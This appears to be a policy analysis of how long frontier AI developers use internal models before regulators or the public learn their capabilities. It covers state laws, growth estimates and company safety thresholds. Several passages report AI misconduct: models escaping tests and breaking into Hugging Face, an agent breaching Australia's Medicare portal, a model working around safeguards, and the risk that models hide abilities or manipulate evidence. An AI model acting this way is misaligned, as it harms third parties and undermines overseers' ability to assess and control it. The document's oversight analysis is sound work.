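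Even a clearly worded duty can miss a model that changes between assessments. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools every day throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company has classified each change as too small to report. The American laws at least require another summary after three months. Under the Code, a developer must update its Model Report when it has reason to believe that changes have materially undermined its safety argument. This can prompt an update sooner than a fixed schedule would, but only if the developer recognises and admits the change.

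Regulators' lack of information about internal models makes both problems harder to correct. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers an activity, then demands documents, checks compliance and imposes penalties. With an internal model, the regulator may need the documents to find out whether the law applies, but cannot demand them until it knows that it does. New York's registration identifies the companies but not their internal models.

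Kwon and Casper contrast California's and New York's AI laws with the regulation of nuclear power and medicine. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to monitoring data, and drug companies must send regulators detailed plans and results before and during trials. AI companies send California and New York only summaries, and neither state's law provides for independent checks of them.

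Regulators have some recourse because California and New York both forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But officials first need a reason to suspect that a statement is false, and the penalties are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company subject to it. New York allows the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

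The laws look better if their main purpose is to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to learn about the risks before writing stricter rules. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and lets government bodies check their claims. AEI likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Evidence that arrives on day 78 can still inform next year's legislation, even if it comes too late to affect how the company uses Model M.

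### Efforts to change the rules

In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted a stronger version of SB 53, a California law it had opposed. The request came after OpenAI models escaped from testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes OpenAI as asking the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards". Under SB 53's definition, a break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion may not count as a critical safety incident unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

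California's governor had until 30 September to sign the year's bills, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed three tasks for the state: strengthening the means of evaluating models, ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update three definitions in SB 53. These definitions, which do not include one for "extensively", determine which models and developers the law covers.

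Two New York bills would address gaps in the RAISE Act. One, which the New York State Senate (2026) sent to committee in May, would require the state office to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028. The office could use these standards to specify when internal use becomes extensive, though almost 18 months too late for Model M. The other, which the New York State Assembly (2026) sent to committee in July, would require each large developer to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would see everything the company had sent to the state, including its internal-use summaries, and check whether the company had followed its framework. From 2029, the state would have to accredit the verifiers. The annual check would discourage false summaries, but it would not make companies submit them sooner.

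Congress could also remove some existing duties by passing the Great American AI Act with its three-year bar on state rules that apply before deployment. The bar would probably end the internal-use summaries and the review before extensive use that California and New York require. For Model M, the first required risk report could then move from day 78 to day 98, the day the model is released.

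## How far internal models run ahead, and how much changes meanwhile

Unless there is an incident, the developer of the hypothetical Model M can use it for 78 days before telling any government what the model can do. What outsiders miss in that time depends on how far ahead of public models it is on the first day and how quickly the company improves on it, and there is little evidence on either.

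### Gaps with published dates

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February 2026 and published the system card on 7 April, according to *Overview*, a third-party guide to the card. The 42-day gap matches the "at least six weeks" that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy reports. But in April Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. Everyone else had to wait for the next model in the line, Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). In the system card, Anthropic describes Fable 5 as the general-use form of a new model, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

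| Model | First internal use | What happened outside | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026: announcement, with access for selected partners | 42 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, followed by Claude Fable 5 | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026: general release of the next model in the line | 105 days |
| GPT-4 | About six months before release | 14 March 2023: public release | About 180 days |

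Two models are too few for an average, though the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers weeks or months of internal use normal. The dates are also not strictly comparable. Anthropic's date is for an early version, so the model it announced in April was not exactly the one staff first used. OpenAI spent some of GPT-4's six months on testing, which is not strictly internal use.

A table like this also leaves out the longest gaps, because they belong to models that are still inside the company.

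### What outsiders know about unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported in the November Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The article relies on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who described the models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

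These accounts include no test scores or dates of first use, so "far more powerful" could mean three months of progress or a year. A large gap between internal and released models supports the case of some insiders who want companies to stop training new models, and it also makes the companies look more advanced. In the replies Mills quotes, OpenAI and Anthropic discuss safety and the pace of releases but neither confirm nor deny the size of the gap.

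Published mathematics is firmer evidence. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for more than 150 years when, in November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof made with an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model behind it, so these results show what the models could do before release, though not how long the companies had been using them.

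The companies also chose to publish these results. They gain publicity from a famous proof but keep cheaper training methods secret, so outsiders are likely to hear about a model's mathematics before its AI research. The break-in at Hugging Face was an exception. Unreleased models were responsible for it, and it revealed their hacking ability though no one at OpenAI had planned an announcement.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

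Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is the clearest public account of how internal models affect research. Its best-known figure, that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, covers only production code. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is conservative because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's work and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

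This share measures who writes the code, but not how much faster the research goes. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code per engineer since 2024 "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Faster coding also leaves people with more to check, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes how far such bottlenecks limit the gain. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

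overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose writing code used to take half of a researcher's time and is now eight times faster. The whole job is then 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed. If coding had taken 80 per cent of the time, the same speedup would make the job 3.3 times faster.

Anthropic's reported fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams. It is the median of their own estimates of how productive they were compared with working without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised another staff survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them.

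In the first weeks of internal use, employees also credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions that did not hold up on closer inspection, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a forum post that quotes the system card. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in the model to human research. So the best-documented capability jump of 2026 is not evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research.

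Controlled tests avoid some of these problems. With each release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so it does not carry over to training frontier models.

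Anthropic also tested models' judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had chosen badly, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Models have become good at carrying out experiments and spotting a poor next step, but are much less likely to improve on a good one.

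The critic Gary Marcus, quoted by Fudan University, called Anthropic's account a "bait and switch" because most of its evidence concerns programming tools under human supervision, which are very different from AI that improves itself. Fudan University also points out that Anthropic published the account three days after filing confidentially to go public. Investors may pay more for a company's shares if they believe its models speed up its own research. Marcus's objection is strong against predictions of research without humans, but it matters less for disclosure, since a supervised model can also help the company develop the next one sooner.

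### METR's estimate for Anthropic

An outside assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed in November. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to the AI news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

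The estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed applies to well-specified tasks. It is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a year brings about 23 months of progress at the old pace.

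Other choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

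Mowshowitz observes that public models alone fit a single step up at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but thinks Anthropic's recent internal models rule out that reading. Including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Greenblatt, whose case for scheduled reports depends on fairly gradual progress, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

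Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what they covered. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

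METR also learned more than the public did from Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the acceleration from AI as "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

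METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. Its staff had started work at Anthropic on 12 August, so an outsider could have learned this long before the public did.

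### Why doubling progress may take ten times the labour

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how the same company can have both an eightfold rise in code and a twofold rise in progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If algorithms normally supply a share a of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling total progress requires algorithms to improve k times as fast, where:

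a × k + (1 − a) = 2, so k = 1 + 1/a

Algorithms have to improve three times as fast if they supply half the progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they supply two-thirds. These figures match Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times from internal models.

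The agreement between these figures is weaker support than it seems, because earlier staff estimates were probably too high and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counted for a third of the research process instead of half, tripling the rate of discovery would take 27 times as much labour. Still, the calculation shows that each researcher can produce much more while AI progress speeds up far less.

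Cotra also thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed its own "dramatic acceleration" threshold of twice the usual pace. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with measures of activity such as code written or experiments run, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

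A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), found that the system's abilities were uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A system that can do some tasks that take days can therefore still be unreliable at shorter ones.

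*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the new data to challenge forecasts based on benchmarks. One such forecast implied that the strongest models on 1 September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times as long as OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times as long as Google's (about nine minutes). Comparing estimates for the same models reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

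Naam's addendum responds to several objections, including that some real tasks may be impossible. This could matter a good deal at 80 per cent reliability. If 15 per cent of the tasks in a sample were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has not published comparable data, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

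Agents that can handle only short tasks now could still improve quickly. But Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Estimates of how much changes during a disclosure delay should therefore allow for the possibility that practical research ability grows more slowly than benchmarks suggest.

### How much ability grows during a delay

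Suppose that some measure of ability doubles every T days. During a delay of L days, the ability of the best models grows by a factor of:

2^(L/T)

If progress runs m times faster than the trend from which T comes, the factor is:

2^(mL/T)

A common choice for T comes from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that a model completes with 50 per cent reliability. Anthropic's June publication gives a doubling time of roughly four months, down from seven months in an earlier period. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), looks at public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

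Four months is about 120 days, which gives the following growth:

| Delay | At the trend's pace (m = 1) | Twice as fast (m = 2) | Four times as fast (m = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days (Mythos Preview, until its announcement) | 1.27 | 1.62 | 2.6 |
| 78 days (Model M, until the first state summaries) | 1.57 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| 90 days | 1.68 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 98 days (Model M, until release) | 1.76 | 3.1 | 9.6 |
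| 113 days (METR's public finding on Anthropic's July models) | 1.92 | 3.7 | 13.6 |
| 180 days (roughly GPT-4) | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

If the best model can handle 12-hour tasks when a 90-day delay begins, the best model at the end can handle tasks of about 20 hours at the trend's pace, 34 hours at twice that pace and 96 hours at four times. The fourfold pace is hypothetical and faster than anything METR considers likely at present.

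It is less clear which of the first two columns fits Anthropic today. METR measured the doubled pace against the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The models Anthropic uses to illustrate the four-month trend date from March 2024 to about March 2026, so the trend mostly describes the older pace. That favours the second column, though it involves a little double counting.

But the same examples show no acceleration in task length. It rose from about four minutes to an hour and a half in the first year, a factor of 22.5, and then to 12 hours in the second, a factor of eight, so the doubling time was about 81 days in the first year and 122 in the second. Anthropic's benchmark index could have sped up while task length did not, in which case the first column would be the better guide to task length.

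For a 90-day delay, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace gives growth by a factor of 2.0 to 4.8. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid progress, likewise says of forecasts in general that past observations are noisy and that small differences in acceleration can greatly change when something happens.

The doubling time is fairly well established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. A 10 per cent change in either direction would mean that time horizons grow by a factor of between 1.60 and 1.78 over 90 days. The time horizons themselves are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The reanalysis could not test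 whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it had, the doubling time could change too.

### What the trend leaves out

METR's measure mostly covers work that a computer can check. The November update included tasks that call for judgement, and models did poorly on them. AI models designed evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that can complete tasks twice as long therefore may not be twice as good at choosing a research direction. A company also cannot tell from a 50 per cent success rate how much unsupervised work it can trust the model with.

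The measure also treats a model as equally useful to everyone who has it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. The figure is loose, but a company can set thousands of copies to work on its research, while a customer pays for each hour of a single copy's work. Two organisations with the same model may therefore get very different amounts of research from it, and the gap can grow even if the model doesn't change.

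A sudden jump escapes the formula for another reason. Exponential growth is a smooth line drawn through a series of steps, since a company gets a new model only every so often. The formula gives a factor of 1 on the first day of internal use, as if nothing had changed yet. In fact the whole jump from the previous model has already happened, and outsiders are already behind. If the new model is J times as capable as the best public one, and the company keeps improving on it during the delay, the gap becomes:

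J × 2^(mL/T)

If Model M starts out twice as capable as the best public model and is released 98 days later, the company's best model by then would be 3.5 times as capable as the best public one, assuming progress at the trend's pace. At twice that pace, it would be 6.2 times as capable. Both figures assume that other companies have released nothing better in the meantime.

A jump by a factor of J equals T × log₂ J days of ordinary progress, where T is the doubling time in days. With a doubling time of 120 days, a twofold jump equals 120 days of progress and a fourfold jump equals 240. On the first day of internal use, a fourfold jump would use up the entire six-month safety margin that Greenblatt proposes for scheduled reports.

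Past trends cannot predict when such a jump will come. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests that researchers inside one company may make an unexpected advance, which no one could foresee from competitors' earlier scores. Tests can also fail to show how large the jump is. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could then measure. A model that could handle 40-hour tasks might have received much the same result.

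## Whether anyone detects a jump while the model is still internal

A capability threshold has no effect on the hypothetical Model M until someone tests the model against it and reports the result. The calculations so far are based on staff recognising what Model M can do in 14 days. Events in 2026 suggest that 14 days is optimistic, even for companies that are looking for a jump in capability.

### The thresholds for automated AI research

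Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a threshold for AI research automation in a written safety policy. The policies are version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025; and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which METR compared with other companies' policies in December 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
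|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | AI use makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
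| When tests run | No fixed points in a model's life; risk reports every three to six months, plus analyses of some individual models | Before release, and for agents used only internally if they substantially advance the frontier | At regular intervals, to give warning before a model reaches a threshold |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Google's internal governance bodies |
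| What follows | Stronger security and monitoring, and outside review if the public report is heavily redacted | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development too | Stronger security, and a reviewed safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

In each case the company that built the model also decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will determine this.

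Anthropic's second route is a doubling of the pace of progress. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed has to bring two such years of progress, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic compares the current pace with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.

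Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. Otherwise, it mainly plans to do more of what it already does, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for problems.

OpenAI's Critical level has two signs, either of which is sufficient. The first is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The second is several months of progress at a rate of one full generation of improvement about every four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI calls the second sign a lagging indicator. If "several" means three months, the company could build three new generations before meeting it.

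A threshold also has to change what the company does. OpenAI rated its model GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. Under its policy, that rating should bring protections against deceptive or unpredictable behaviour when the company uses the model heavily for its own research. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented those protections. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its safety rules, so the policy may soon change.

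### How Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser ones and is limited to approved organisations. Anthropic judged that the model did not meet its threshold for automated research.

METR had examined an earlier snapshot of the model, and its summary for the system card gives its observations as of 23 September (METR, 2026). METR had API access to the model, received answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an Anthropic researcher. It also tested the model on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

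The model did well on this task. METR concluded from this result, and from what Anthropic had told it, that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on work whose results a computer can check. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

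That evidence bears mostly on Anthropic's first route, replacing the research staff. The second route depends on the pace of progress across the company, which nobody can measure from one model's score. Evidence about that pace had been building for months.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Date that Anthropic's August risk report describes | 117 |
| 14 August | Anthropic's report becomes public; it finds the threshold not met | 87 |
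| 23 September | METR records its observations on Mythos 5.2 | 47 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed | 4 |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases the model and again finds the threshold not met | 0 |

In its August report, Anthropic estimated the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to a news report on Webull, the company had become less confident in this estimate because scores on its most concrete tests had begun to level off near the maximum and no longer rose much with ability. METR later found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

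Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts most of Anthropic's judgements on the new model but objects to this one, because only days earlier METR had estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times. Cotra had also concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. METR estimates the acceleration at about 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be above or below two. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold counts as met if the company determines that it is, so an uncertain case counts as not met. OpenAI handled an uncertain case the other way. After testing a new model's hacking ability, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, and told the public the next day. By that standard, Anthropic would have had to treat its threshold for the pace of progress as met.

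These dates only set limits on when internal use began. METR had a working snapshot at least 47 days before release. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model helped its engineers with otherwise infeasible software migrations during testing before release. That is real work, so internal use as defined here had begun before 9 November. If it had begun by 23 September, the disclosure delay for this model was at least 43 days. METR's report of 5 November discussed the snapshot only as "Model 3 Early", so readers learned of a strong new model four days before they could learn its name.

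### Tests that the models outgrow

In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but could not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR (2026) wrote that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. METR still thought the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

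For the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) changed its method and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI research ability. METR supplemented this with its own tests, run during ten business days of access. When outsiders run out of hard tasks, they depend more on evidence that the company has selected, even if the company is honest.

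A saturated test can also make a high score easier to dismiss. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that a version of the model trained without refusals scored in the range linked to one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. That judgment may well be right, but the test can't set off a trigger if its high scores are treated as inconclusive.

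Harder tests take time to build, and some of the most important ones are slow to run. A realistic test of whether a model can manage a month-long research project may take weeks, and by then the company may already have a better model.

### Abilities that appear with better tools

A model's score depends on how testers use it. Suppose a model solves a research problem on 10 per cent of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is:

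1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model solves a task in 10 per cent of independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. A tester who allows one attempt will usually see the model fail, even though an engineer who runs 20 copies will usually get a solution.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model write out its reasoning, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. METR found that only seven of the twelve company policies it compared included a plan to draw out a model's full abilities.

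Engineers also keep building tools after the tests end. If staff connect Model M in March to a better system for running experiments, it may do research that it could not do in January, although its weights are the same. A rule that requires new tests only when the weights change would miss this jump, and the auditor's hash would still match.

### Many small steps

Thresholds based on the speed of progress have a particular problem, because a change of speed takes time to stand out from errors in measurement. Suppose that an index of ability normally rises by g points a month and that progress becomes m times faster. After t months, the index is (m − 1) × g × t points above the old trend. If the measurements may be off by e points, the change becomes visible only when:

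t > e / ((m − 1) × g)

Suppose an index normally rises one point a month, with an error of three points. If progress doubles in speed, the change takes three months to show. If progress becomes 1.5 times faster, the change takes six months to show. A single jump of five points would show on the first test.

If Anthropic's policy applied to Model M, and the developer needed 90 days to determine that the risk had risen significantly, it would have another 30 days to publish an analysis. The analysis could therefore arrive on day 120, when the developer could already have its next large improvement ready.

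Small steps are also easy to accept one at a time. In Anthropic's biology tests, graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken them 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic did not think this crossed its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what number would have crossed it and doubted that this method would catch a step change in advance. The same question applies to research automation. A company that sets the threshold score before testing has less room to explain away a high result.

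### Reliance on staff judgement

As tests have become less informative, companies have relied more on what their staff think. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

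Staff who work with a model every day may notice an ability that no test covers, and they know which of its successes needed human help. But they can overestimate or underestimate its abilities. Anthropic's employees, for example, at first credited Mythos Preview with research contributions that proved to be largely human work. Staff also have a stake in the answer, because finding that the model has crossed a threshold brings extra work and perhaps delay.

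AI models may also influence the evidence used to assess them. Anthropic warns in its policy that, once research is automated, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be skilled at deception. It therefore recommends that developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence. A model that recognises a test could also hide what it can do. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes measurements of whether the model recognised tests without saying so.

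### What a company chooses to publish

Outsiders can sometimes learn of a jump from the company itself. Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased model, called only Model 2, that was stronger than its public ones. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the model as one of many exploratory versions it trains and evaluates without intending to release. A rule that applied only at release would not have required Anthropic to report on Model 2.

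The report appeared 30 days after the date it described, the longest gap that Anthropic's policy allows. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of such reports but came to value this one because it disclosed alarming facts that Anthropic could have withheld. The public learned about Model 2 well before a release could have revealed it, but learned only what Anthropic chose to include.

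### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator does not have to wait for a report. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. The evaluators are to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the training process. These duties do not include detecting capability jumps, although someone with that much access might well notice one.

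Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had such access. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. More organisations may notice more problems, but an evaluator whose agreement covers only one part of the company's work may never see a new model that another team is using.

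METR published its assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress 85 days after starting work, which gives some idea of how quickly this kind of work produces public information. Lorica notes that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. A permanent team should be faster because it would not have to learn its way around the company each time. It could also publish a short warning before a full study.

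Suppose an embedded evaluator notices Model M's jump on day 10. If the agreement allows a short public notice within two weeks, outsiders learn of the jump by day 24. If the evaluator can disclose it only in a study that takes 85 days, outsiders learn of it on day 95, three days before release. Noticing the jump early helps a regulator only if the agreement also lets the evaluator report it early.

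### Incidents as accidental evidence

Some of the clearest evidence about internal models in 2026 came from incidents. After an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI tightened the limits on its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

But a company may not notice its own incidents. By Anthropic's account, the earliest of several similar incidents in its own tests happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. The company began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its failure. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have led Anthropic to look, and the formula for the delay doesn't include this benefit of prompt reporting.

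Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This monitoring works offline, so it finds problems after they happen rather than stopping them. By September it had caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards.

Incidents are a poor way to detect the ability that matters most here, which is speeding up the developer's own research. If a model breaks into someone else's system, the victim may notice, but a model that makes research 1.5 times faster has no victim, and the company has good reason to welcome the speedup.

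### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

This counts as a disclosure delay in the sense used here only if the model was unreleased. That is unclear, because an "OpenAI agent" can run on either a released or an internal model. The case is therefore better evidence of how long a government may wait to hear about an incident than of how long an internal model stays hidden.

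Going by the months alone, the wait was between 63 days (30 June to 1 September) and 121 days (1 June to 30 September). The months also do not show when OpenAI discovered the breach, so it is unclear how much of the wait was due to slow detection and how much to slow reporting. If news of Model M took as long, it would reach a government between 16 March and 13 May. The developer could have a similarly large improvement ready by 12 May, one day before the later date.

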